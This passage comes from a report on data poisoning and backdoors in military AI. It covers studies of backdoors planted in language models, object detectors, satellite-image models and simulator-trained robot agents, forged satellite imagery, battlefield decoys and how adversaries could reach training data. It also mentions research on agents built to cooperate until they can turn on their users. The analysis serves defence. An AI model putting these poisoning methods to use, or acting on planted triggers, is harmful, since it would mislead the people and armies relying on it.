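This coincidence removes much of the apparent contradiction. It doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share, because TNO's dataset had a fixed size and the two rose together. Souly and colleagues separated them by keeping the number of poisoned examples constant and changing the amount of clean data, both when training models from scratch and in fine-tuning. In one fine-tuning test, an existing model learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect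 on the attack's success. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, reached the same conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs, though none of their backdoors worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

A plausible explanation is that clean data don't contradict a backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in them, adding more gives the model no evidence about what the trigger means. By contrast, in an attack on overall accuracy, correctly labelled tanks help counteract tanks labelled "truck", so the share of poisoned data should matter.

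Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that kind of damage in language models. They corrupted a known share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

They prove that if training responds smoothly to the poison, the exponent *a* should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. They can explain this if rare examples carry much of the information in the data, but the explanation rests partly on an assumption about real language models. Developers can dilute this sort of poison by adding clean data, but that probably does little against a backdoor.

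The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is near-constant in the sense that it stays about the same as the clean data grow, but it varies a great deal with what the model has to learn. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small fine-tuned language model needed only about 23 poisoned examples for a success rate above 90%, and its scores on the ordinary test set hardly changed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of up to ten pieces of text that all had to be present. The model needed more examples as the number of pieces grew, and with ten pieces most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. There is no reason to treat the 250 documents cited in headlines as a safe limit or as a sufficient dose for a military system.

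The share of poisoned data still affects whether anyone notices it. If 20% of the images in a training set are poisoned, a person who checks 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered image. If 250 altered images are hidden among a million, a person who checks 1,000 at random has only a 22% chance of seeing one. A small military dataset is therefore easier to check than the huge public collections that most ready-made models depend on.

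### What is different about detectors

The language models learned a backdoor after training on each poisoned document only once. TNO's detectors were trained on a similar number of poisoned images 30 times and still didn't learn a clear one. Fine-tuning alone can't explain this difference, because language models also learn backdoors during fine-tuning.

The type of trigger is one likely reason. A phrase consists of the same tokens every time, whereas a slightly transparent patch looks different on snow than on grass. A patch 10 pixels across also covers only about 0.1% of an image 320 pixels square. TNO's patch was in the corner and had to change the label of a vehicle elsewhere in the image. A detector that classifies each object mainly from the pixels around it may give the corner little weight.

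How well poisoning works also depends on the task. A detector can report several classes for the same object, so adding a false one doesn't necessarily remove the true one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested the variant of BadDet that puts the trigger on the object itself. On everyday photographs, three detectors reported the attacker's class for more than 99% of marked objects, which is almost complete success by the usual measure. But they also still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of these objects. In such a case, an operator would see two boxes on one vehicle, labelled "tank" and "truck", and might well look again. For two of the four detector designs in the study, some double detections remained even at a poisoning rate of 100%.

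Making an object disappear was even less reliable. One existing attack succeeded 29% of the time against one detector and 98% against another. Dunnett and colleagues got consistent results, 97% or more on the same photographs, only by also changing the loss that the detector minimises in training, which requires control of the training process as well as the data. An army is therefore exposed to the weaker attack if it trains its own detector on outside images, and to the stronger one if it uses a detector that somebody else trained.

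Triggers are also less effective as physical objects than as digital edits. In the tests on traffic signs, the stronger attack hid 93% to 98% of signs from the model when the researchers added the trigger digitally, and 60% to 85% when they put a physical trigger on real signs. On a tank, mud, distance and camouflage nets would presumably make the trigger even less effective.

However, detectors do not always need poisoning rates as high as TNO's. Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoning alone worked well on traffic signs against YOLOv5, a relative of the two detectors TNO used. The poisoned detector assigned the attacker's class to 97% of marked signs and the true class to only 3%. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked YOLOv3 itself, using an arrangement of objects as the trigger, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rose until the poisoning rate reached about 0.9% and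 then levelled off, while performance on ordinary images stayed stable. That result comes from a single test video, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a detector needs a 40% poisoning rate. TNO's high rates seem better explained by its small dataset and particular patch than by anything about detectors in general.

Recent work on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, is more worrying. These models are useful for driving and for mapping roads and ground from above. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Pixels* that earlier research mostly tried to make models label objects as background, such as a car as road. Their attacks also made models label one object as another, detect objects on empty ground, and label one kind of background as another, such as pavement as road. Some attacks affected only the object that carried the trigger, or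 worked only under a further condition, such as the car being red.

Zhang and colleagues report that their attack had a high success rate across seven models and three datasets, with little effect on how the models handled clean images. They optimised the trigger and picked pairs of classes that the model already found similar, so part of the improvement over older attacks comes from better preparation. Their main setting was driving, and nobody has published an equivalent test on military terrain data. A vehicle that steers by such a model could mistake a ditch for a track in the same way, but it is unknown how many poisoned images that would take.

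Rare classes may take the least poisoned data to attack. According to *RPP* (2026), a poisoning rate of 0.3% can give a success rate above 95% when some classes in a dataset are far more common than others, as is often the case in military data. In a collection of 50,000 images, that rate means 150 poisoned images, while the collection might hold only five genuine pictures of a certain missile launcher.

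## Can satellite images and maps be forged or poisoned?

People can forge satellite images well enough to deceive a casual viewer, and some have published altered or invented images during wars. Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that learn from satellite images, but only in experiments on their own models. There is no public evidence that forged satellite images have corrupted a military model.

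### The bridge that isn't there

The worry became public in March 2019, when Todd Myers, automation lead in NGA's technology directorate, warned at a conference that China was using generative adversarial networks to make computers detect things in satellite images that were not there (Tucker, 2019, *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon*). In such a system, one network generates images, another classifies them as real or generated, and both improve by competing. Myers gave the example of soldiers who train to reach a bridge by a certain route, then arrive and find no bridge.

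Outsiders could not check the claim about China. Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and colleagues looked for AI-made satellite images to study but found none that were public or easy to obtain. *Deep fake geography* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they made their own.

Researchers used CycleGAN, software that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, to turn street maps into satellite images. One network turns the map into an image and another turns the image back into a map. Training penalises differences between the original and recovered maps, which keeps the roads and buildings in place. After training the software on images of Seattle or Beijing, the researchers gave it the street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle. It produced images of Tacoma's streets with Seattle's low houses and greenery, or with Beijing's taller buildings and their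 shadows.

The team also built a detector that used 26 measures of colour, texture and fine detail. Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021) reports that it caught 94% of the fakes but had an "overall reliability" of 73%. Half of the 8,064 images were real, so if "reliability" means accuracy, the detector also called 48% of the real images fake. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives better figures for the same method. It reports that the detector caught 92% of the fakes and that 83% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies that it also flagged about 19% of the real ones. That rate is still far too high for screening a large collection. If one image in 1,000 were fake, the detector would probably flag it, along with about 190 real ones.

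Chen and colleagues then built a detector that classified every test image correctly. It relies on the generator, CycleGAN, reproducing broad shapes better than fine detail such as edges. One version had only 812 parameters and still reached an F1 score of 99.9%. A model that small can hardly have learned what cities look like. CycleGAN probably leaves much the same mark on every image it makes. If so, the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would work on images from other generators.

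### One deceived analyst or a corrupted model

Myers's false bridge would deceive the people planning one mission until somebody looked at another photograph. A forged image in a training set can do harm for much longer, because deleting the file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

Corrupting a model also takes a different sort of forgery from deceiving a planner, who has to be shown a particular place convincingly. The forged image has to teach the model a false association, and the place it shows hardly matters. A realistic picture of an invented bridge, labelled "bridge", would do a bridge detector little harm and might even help it. Developers add artificial images when they have too few real ones, and datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, distinguishes this from presenting artificial images as authentic.

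Even artificial pictures made without intent to deceive carry some risk. If nearly all the training pictures of a rare missile launcher come from one generator, the model may learn to recognise traces left by the generator instead of the launcher.

The public cases from recent conflicts all concern images meant for human viewers. On 28 February 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a colour image on X of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. SpaceNews' *How AI undermines trust in geospatial imagery* (2026) reports that it closely resembled a picture the satellite company Vantor had released earlier that day. Vantor's picture came from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Stephen Wood, senior director of Vantor's news bureau, told SpaceNews that MizarVision had coloured the picture with an AI program. He said he had never before seen anyone digitally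 alter one of the company's images without permission.

The colour would not have misled an analyst who only wanted to know whether a ship was burning. The image would be worse as training data, because a program estimated its colours, and a model trained on many such images would learn those estimates as the real colours of paint, water and vegetation.

Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes a fake picture of a damaged base. Real satellite images later confirmed that the base had been damaged, but not in the way the fake showed. Checking only whether the base had been hit would therefore not have exposed the forgery.

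In July 2026, Google paused a new Google Earth feature that let users create fake satellite images with a single click. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* shows a fake Russian missile silo, made with the feature, beside a real one. It considers such images unlikely on their own to start wars or influence targeting, which seems right for countries with their own satellites, but warns that they could easily cause panic and confusion. Michigan Public adds the concern that governments will now find it easier to dismiss genuine images as fake.

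Google says it watermarks all these images. Developers can check for the watermark to keep them out of a training set, but this check will miss images from generators that don't add one.

### Backdoors in satellite-image models

Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola of the College of William & Mary carried out the first backdoor experiments on satellite images as part of geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which began in 2019. They used UC Merced, a public collection of overhead pictures of different kinds of land use, and a set of road images graded by surface quality. According to *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the attack put a white square 25 pixels wide in the corner of some training images and gave those images a false label.

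The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending strongly on the true class of the image and the class the attacker wanted the model to predict instead. Common features of satellite images also made a difference. Each pixel in a UC Merced image covers about 30 centimetres, so the trigger square corresponds to a white patch 7.6 metres across, and many roofs look like that from above. A model that mistook every white patch for the trigger would make errors on clean images, which may explain some of the failures. The two defences the team tried were not reliable either.

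Anyone who looks at the images can see a backdoor trigger such as a white square. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) therefore hid the trigger. Their method separates an image into broad variations in brightness and fine detail, then blends in the broad variations of a second image and leaves the fine detail alone, so the result looks almost identical to the original. They report that the attack had high success rates on four public image collections, both against models that label a whole image and against models that label every pixel.

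However, the hidden trigger exists only as a change to an image file, so an attacker would have to alter the images that the model receives in use to activate the backdoor. Someone with that access could paste in a false bridge instead, but an analyst looking at the same image would not notice the hidden trigger. The white square is easier to spot, but it could in principle be an object on the ground.

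Many satellites record more than the three colours of a photograph, and Islam and colleagues used this to plant a backdoor through the training data. Their main dataset, EuroSAT, has about 27,000 images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, each with 13 wavelength bands. They added a white square as a trigger to 10% of the training images in each class and labelled those images "river". Eight published defences struggled to detect or remove the backdoor, and none worked when the trigger was in only some of the bands. Several were developed for ordinary photographs, on the assumption that a trigger would appear in every band. Inspecting the images by eye may not help either, since a normal colour view shows only three of the 13 bands.

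The attacker in this experiment controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor could, rather than only adding images to a dataset. EuroSAT's images are also coarse. The sharpest bands have pixels 10 metres wide, so a physical trigger would have to be very large, as well as bright in the chosen bands.

The models in these experiments classified land, roads or scenes rather than finding vehicles, so the results apply more directly to software that maps terrain than to a tank detector. The experiments also predate today's geospatial foundation models, and it remains unclear how many altered images it would take to plant a backdoor in one.

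*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack on models that developers have fine-tuned from a public pre-trained one. By studying the public model, an attacker can find small changes to an image that also fool the fine-tuned versions, without knowing their training data or task. This is evasion, not poisoning, but it shows that a weakness in a shared model can survive fine-tuning, and a planted weakness might survive in the same way.

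### Detectors and unfamiliar forgeries

Developers could run a forgery detector over their images before training. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how reliable such detectors are. Zaveri and Maiya, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, tested 20 image models on authentic satellite pictures and on pictures with AI-generated content, small pixel changes, or patches designed to fool other models. When the test images resembled the training images, the models generally recognised the generated content and the patches, but had most trouble telling authentic pictures from those with small pixel changes. The models were less dependable on new variants of the manipulations and on images from outside sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a strong benchmark score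 does not necessarily mean reliable screening in practice.

Clean-label poisoning also works through small pixel changes, so it may be hard to detect in a training set for the same reason, although Zaveri and Maiya did not test for it.

Detectors may do badly on new forgeries because the fakes they were trained on were too easy to spot. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports blurred images, warped objects and even website logos in existing collections. A detector trained on such images could learn to look for logos instead of signs of forgery.

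Arndt and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made a harder test set of 30 authentic and 30 altered pictures. They altered ten by pasting in a random square from another image, and another ten by cutting out an object, such as a car or a helipad, and pasting it somewhere plausible. For the last ten, they filled in part of the image with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They kept the inserted cars and aircraft at their true size because the wrong scale would reveal the forgery.

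Each picture comes with a record of which pixels changed, so testers can check whether a detector finds the altered area. But the set is too small to measure a detector's success rate precisely. If a detector caught 24 of the 30 forgeries, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

One way to prepare for unknown generators is to focus on what real images have in common. *SimLBR* (2026) describes a detector of this kind. Its developers trained it on fakes from two generators and tested it on all ten in RSFake-1M, a collection of 500,000 real and 500,000 artificial satellite images. They say the approach generalises to any generator. The approach is sensible, but all ten generators are diffusion models, so the test can't support so broad a claim.

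*SFNet* (2025) points out that forgers can alter different scenes in different ways, so a detector can't rely on finding the same flaw in all of them. Geoawesome, a geospatial website, notes that cropping an image, compressing it again or taking a screenshot removes common traces of forgery. Images from social media have often been through all three before a developer collects them.

### Checking against other satellites

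A suspect satellite image can be checked against images from other satellites, which a forger can't easily alter. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) describes growing fleets of satellites that can photograph the same place as often as every 20 minutes, with sharp images increasingly for sale. A planner who sees a new bridge in one image can buy an image from a different company to check that it exists. NGA can also compare public images with classified ones. Mark Andress, then its chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’* that an engineering team certifies images and the data attached to them before the agency accepts them.

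Taking a second picture works well in Myers's example because a bridge stays where it is. It works less well for a ship or a missile launcher, which may leave before the next satellite passes. Clouds can also hide the place, and nobody can take another picture of a 2015 event that only one satellite photographed.

Training sets also contain far too many images for people to check this way. Chen and colleagues think comparing images with those from other satellites, or with other data sources, would take government analysts too long to be practical. At five minutes an image, checking the 1.4 million images that NGA shares with outsiders would take one person about 58 years of full-time work. Software could do much of the comparison, but only if each image still has its date and coordinates. A program that gathers pictures from the internet and cuts them into small tiles can easily lose that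 information.

Comparing images from different satellites would miss some kinds of poisoning. A real image of a tank mislabeled "truck" still matches the other satellites' images. The pixel changes in clean-label poisoning are also much smaller than the ordinary differences between two satellites' images, such as differences in shadow and viewing angle.

A limited check could still be worthwhile. If a collection contains five pictures of a certain missile launcher, an analyst can compare all five with other sources in an afternoon, and a single forgery among them would matter a great deal.

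Giving the model data from several kinds of sensors may also help. RAND, a US research organisation, found that combining such data reduces the risk from attacks that hide objects. A model that needs radar and ordinary images to agree should also be harder to poison, since the attacker would have to corrupt both. The 13 bands of a Sentinel-2 image don't provide the same protection if they arrive in one file, because whoever can alter one band can probably alter the others.

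### False entries on maps

Mapmakers invented places long before AI. Some added fictional towns to catch people who copied their maps. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography*, a reprint of a University of Washington press release, describes an official Michigan highway map from the 1970s with two invented towns, "Beatosu" and "Goblu". The names were a joke about a university sports rivalry.

A traveller who looks for Goblu soon discovers the mistake, but a model that gets its labels from a map might not. An invented town can mislead the model, just as a missing village can. An attacker could therefore create false labels by changing a publicly editable map, without altering any images.

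## Can the learning environment itself be tampered with?

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, points out that when an agent learns by trial and error, the environment produces the data as the agent interacts with it. An attacker therefore has no finished dataset to edit, but whoever writes the environment decides what the agent experiences. Developers often use an environment that somebody else wrote. The AlphaDogfight agents, for example, flew an open-source model of the F-16, and a laboratory supplied some of their practice opponents.

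Tampering is harder to detect in a simulator than in a stored dataset. An inspector can open a dataset's files, check a sample and compare them with an older copy. A tampered simulator generates false experience during training, in response to the agent's actions, and developers may never store that experience. Even if they do, there is usually no older copy to compare it with, because an agent that acts differently gets different experience. A checksum can confirm that the simulator is the version its supplier released, but this doesn't help if the supplier is the attacker.

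### Attacks that needed the rewards

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted the first known backdoors in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The agents played six Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. The attack put a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of some training frames and replaced the reward for those frames with +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it did not. Altering 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025%, was enough to plant a backdoor. The agents played normally until the patch appeared, and then played badly. Existing defences, designed for classifiers, did not work.

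Kiourti and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies the training environment. Their attack worked even when the attacker could not change the agent's actions, but the attacker still had to control the rewards.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards also have a weakness. Suppose that obeying the trigger makes a simulated vehicle crash, while ignoring it lets the vehicle earn 10 more points. If the attacker gives +1 for obeying and −1 for ignoring, obeying is worth 1 point and ignoring is worth 9, so the agent will ignore the trigger. If the attacker raises the reward for obeying to 20 points, the agent will obey, but it may also take detours to collect that reward more often, and its developers may notice.

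One experimental attack adjusted each false reward to what the agent stood to gain or lose at that moment, and it worked at poisoning rates below 0.05%. The attacker needed access to the computer that trained the agent, to read the record of each practice run and change it before the agent learned from it. An intruder with that much access could do a lot of other damage, so the experiment is weak evidence about the risk from a simulator that someone buys or downloads.

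### Attacking through the simulator alone

Many robotics simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive a command and return the next state of the simulated world. The developer's own code computes the reward, so a malicious simulator maker cannot see or change it, which rules out the earlier attacks.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker does not need access to the rewards. Their research, partly funded by DARPA, describes an attack called Daze, in which the altered simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the exercise continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's commands with random ones for a while. A robot that can't control its movements does badly at almost any task, so the developer's untampered reward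 falls.

Suppose the agent can expect 100 more points when the trigger appears. If it obeys, it can still expect 100, and if it doesn't, it can expect 80, so it learns to obey. It never learns that obeying is dangerous, because in this simulator accelerating towards another vehicle has no bad effect while the trigger is in view.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. They also prove that such a policy is optimal for the original task when there is no trigger. The second result holds because an agent that always takes the attacker's action when triggered never suffers the disruption, so the rest of its training is the same as in an unaltered simulator.

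The proofs assume that acting at random is never part of the best policy, which is true for nearly any task worth training a machine to do. They imply that more thorough training offers no protection, because it should bring the agent closer to a policy that responds to the trigger. But real training only approximates the best policy, so the theorems don't establish how well the attack works in practice.

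The researchers tested it on three standard MuJoCo tasks and two robot tasks of their own. In the table, attack success is the share of situations containing the trigger in which the agent's command came close to the one the attacker chose. Higher scores are better. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Simulated task | Attack success rate | Score without trigger, poisoned agent | Score, clean agent |
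|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (a one-legged jumper) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (a wheeled robot crossing traffic) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (a robot carrying a ball on a plate) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

Poisoning reduced normal performance by at most 11%, in the Waiter task, and in two tasks the poisoned agents scored slightly higher than the clean ones. Scores varied so much between training runs that differences of this size could easily be due to chance. A developer looking only at the scores would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

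The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The simulator replaced the agent's commands in another 0.2% to 2.3% of steps, depending on the task, but the poisoning rate does not include these. Showing the trigger more often did not make the attack more reliable. In separate trials with Hopper, the success rate was 87% when the trigger appeared in 0.25% of steps (about 5,000 times) and 86% when it appeared in 2%.

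### Two real robots

The team then ran the Intersection and Waiter policies on real robots with depth cameras, which record distance instead of colour. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. Without the foam, the wheeled robot waited for another robot to clear the intersection before crossing. When the foam was present, the wheeled robot began to stop but then drove on and hit the other robot, and the robot waiter turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped its ball.

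These runs show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to a real machine, but not how often it does. The evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, with no count of successes and failures. The 92.3% and 93.2% figures both come from the simulated phase, although a results table in the paper lists them under the heading "Real World Environments". Like a skill, a backdoor also has to cross the simulation gap, and the researchers kept that gap small by building the real test areas to nearly the same size as the simulated ones and putting flat walls around them.

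For the three MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an extra number added to the agent's inputs, which no object in the world would produce. Rathbun and colleagues chose this so they could compare attack methods without having to design a trigger for each task. The results therefore measure how well an agent learns to obey a perfectly clear signal. An enemy in the field would have to produce the signal through the machine's sensors.

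A second sensor can make the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports tests on another small robot, which steered by a camera and a laser scanner. A printed patch can change the camera image while leaving most of the laser readings unchanged, and earlier backdoor methods had limited effect. A method designed for this situation worked better. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned robot still reached its goal without a collision in 89.1% of runs.

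All these tasks are far simpler than combat. Falco, the winning AlphaDogfight agent, received the exact positions and movements of both aircraft, so a painted symbol could not have affected it. A trigger for such an agent would have to appear in that data, perhaps as an unusual manoeuvre by the opponent. The hidden behaviour in the robot tests was only a single fixed action. TrojAI's researchers had mixed results when they tried to plant more complicated behaviour, such as an agent that cooperates until it has an opportunity to turn against its user.

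### Hidden among honest variations

A developer who watched the altered simulator closely would see odd marks or noise in some images, and commands that the simulated robot didn't carry out. These might not look suspicious, because developers who use domain randomisation often add noise to sensor readings and disturb an agent's movements themselves. The depth camera in the Intersection test sometimes recorded zeros across part of the image when it faced a bright object, so a developer could mistake occasional blank areas in simulated images for careful modelling of real sensor faults.

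Random commands may have some of the benefits of legitimate randomisation. In three of four Atari games, agents poisoned by Daze scored higher on average without the trigger than agents poisoned by any of three earlier methods, and in two of the games they also outscored clean agents. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the disturbances may have trained the agents to be more robust.

Legitimate randomisation, however, disturbs the agent whatever it does, while the altered simulator disturbs it only when it has seen the trigger and not taken the action the attacker wants. An inspector would have to find this pattern without knowing the trigger or the action. Robotics developers often run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, so there is a lot to search. The evidence also becomes scarcer during training, because an agent that has learned to obey the trigger rarely sets off the disturbance.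 An inspection of only the last hours of training would therefore probably find the fewest signs of tampering.

### Learning from the battlefield

A system can also learn from a real war, where the enemy controls part of the learning environment without touching any software. If Russian soldiers put an inflatable tank in a field, a Ukrainian drone will take a genuine picture of it. The file will be unaltered and the record of its origin complete, but the label "tank" will be wrong.

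Ukraine has the best-documented programme for training models on combat footage. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat information system, and the ministry keeps adding more. A detector trained on these frames now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA and, the ministry says, finds 70% of all enemy targets.

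Other users are joining quickly. By June 2026, more than 100 companies were training models on a separate Ukrainian collection, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. In August, Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms may use it. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar plan by the company Enabled Intelligence.

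This footage should help prevent many of the failures that come from unrepresentative data, since it shows real targets in real conditions, by day and by night. But a mistake in a shared collection can affect every model trained on it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* says that partners can train models "without direct access to sensitive databases". This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it presumably also makes it hard for a company to check the images for mislabelled decoys, so the company has to trust the ministry's checks.

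### Stripes, dummies and false radio calls

Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported that the Russian army was painting vehicles in bold stripes in June 2026, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint makes vehicles look different from the images a classifier was trained on. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrained the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

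The zebra stripes on Russian military trucks are camouflage, so at first they only deceive a model already in use, but retraining would give Russia another opportunity to deceive it. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that models learn to associate markings and colour patterns with types of target. If the new training images show stripes only on military trucks, a model may learn to identify military trucks by their stripes. Russia could then paint stripes on dummies and leave its real trucks plain. This is conjecture, and none of these reports describes anyone trying it.

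Decoys are also becoming more common. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that the spread of cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic threat recognition calls for decoys that are good enough rather than perfect.

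Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026) reports that Russian forces place easily visible dummy weapons near real ones that are much better hidden. This practice would be especially harmful in training data because an annotator who marks the dummy as a launcher and overlooks the real one puts two errors into a single image. The detector then learns to classify the dummy as a launcher and a well-hidden launcher as background.

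Staged activity can mislead a system just as a staged object can. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. If Russia trained a model on intercepted calls to predict troop movements, the fake call might enter the training data as genuine.

Although the decoys are well documented, there is no public evidence that a mislabelled decoy has damaged a Ukrainian or Russian model, or that either army places decoys to corrupt training data rather than just to waste the enemy's drones. However, most published cases involve decoys that somebody recognised, and successful decoys are less likely to be reported.

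Ukraine has one advantage in labelling inflatable decoys, because an attack drone films its target from closer and closer until impact. If the last frames show a seam in the rubber, an annotator can correct the label on the earlier ones. Footage from reconnaissance drones that stay high up doesn't allow this check.

### When a model labels its own training data

Labelling millions of frames by hand is slow, so developers often use an existing model to propose the labels. This can work well with careful checking, but otherwise the next model learns from the existing model's mistakes, which creates a feedback loop.

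Suppose people label every vehicle under camouflage nets in a first batch of footage, and a detector trained on this batch finds 80% of such vehicles. The army then uses the detector's output to label the next batch, so the 20% it missed count as background. If each new detector finds 80% of the netted vehicles labeled in its training data and none of the others, the second finds 80% of 80%, or 64%. The last column of the table shows the results if reviewers find and label half of the missed vehicles before each retraining.

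| Detector | Netted vehicles found, no review | Netted vehicles found, half the misses restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 69% |
| 4 | 41% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |

If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, every detector in the table scores 80%, so the developers see no decline even though the fifth detector misses two thirds of the netted vehicles in the middle column. With review, the detection rate levels off at about 67%. Real detectors can often find objects that resemble labelled ones even if the labels omit some of them, so the decline would usually be slower than in the table.

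For this to work, reviewers have to look for missed vehicles in footage where the detector reported nothing, and there is far more of that than footage with detections. Reviewers naturally start with the boxes the detector has drawn, but checking those only catches false alarms, such as a decoy marked as a tank.

Ukraine's system could contain such a loop, since the detector trained on Avengers Labs data runs in DELTA, which supplies most of that data. The ministry doesn't say whether the detector's output is ever used as labels or how people check them, so the loop may not exist. It also doesn't explain how it counted "all enemy targets" for the 70% figure. If it counted only the targets that analysts noticed, the figure leaves out every vehicle hidden well enough that both the analysts and the detector missed it.

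Even perfect labels would not remove the problem entirely. If commanders send drones where the detector has reported targets, most new footage will come from places where it already finds them. A unit that hides well will attract fewer drones, so the next training set will contain fewer pictures of the camouflage that worked.

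## How could an opponent reach military training data, and has it happened?

An opponent can corrupt military training data without breaking into a military network, because armed forces get much of their data and many of their models from outside. According to the Brennan Center, the Maven Smart System searches material from data brokers and social media as well as from the military's own drones and sensors. Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that an opponent may only need to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it.

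### Where outsiders can touch the data

Public datasets are the easiest for an opponent to reach. Armed forces have few pictures of their own, so developers start from civilian collections, whose compilers often take pictures from websites that anyone can set up. An opponent who plants pictures on such a site to attack one army also reaches everyone else who uses the collection.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers download a finished one and fine-tune it on a small military dataset. An opponent could publish a useful model that contains a backdoor. Nobody can read the model's parameters, and such models often come with little information about their training data. The opponent would also control the training process, as Dunnett and colleagues had to for their strongest attack on detectors.

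Somebody then has to label the military pictures. Analysts who can tell a T-72 from a T-62 are scarce and busy, so agencies pay contractors, as NGA's plan to spend more than $700 million on labelling suggests. An annotator working for a foreign intelligence service can label tanks as trucks. If three people label each picture and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator can't change a label. But this triples the work, and it fails if two of the three work for the same opponent.

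Armies buy commercial satellite images because their own satellites can't photograph everywhere and they can't show secret pictures to most contractors. An employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its network, could alter images before delivery, and good forgeries are hard to spot. Allies share data because no army has seen every enemy vehicle in every climate. Britain could hardly have collected anything like Ukraine's 5 million combat frames by itself. But an army that receives shared data depends on the sender's security, and a spy in one country's labelling office could affect models in several others.

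Every army needs insiders who can add, correct and delete training data, and they can also corrupt it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, considers using a compromised engineer on the opponent's side the hardest and riskiest way to poison its models, but also the most likely to work.

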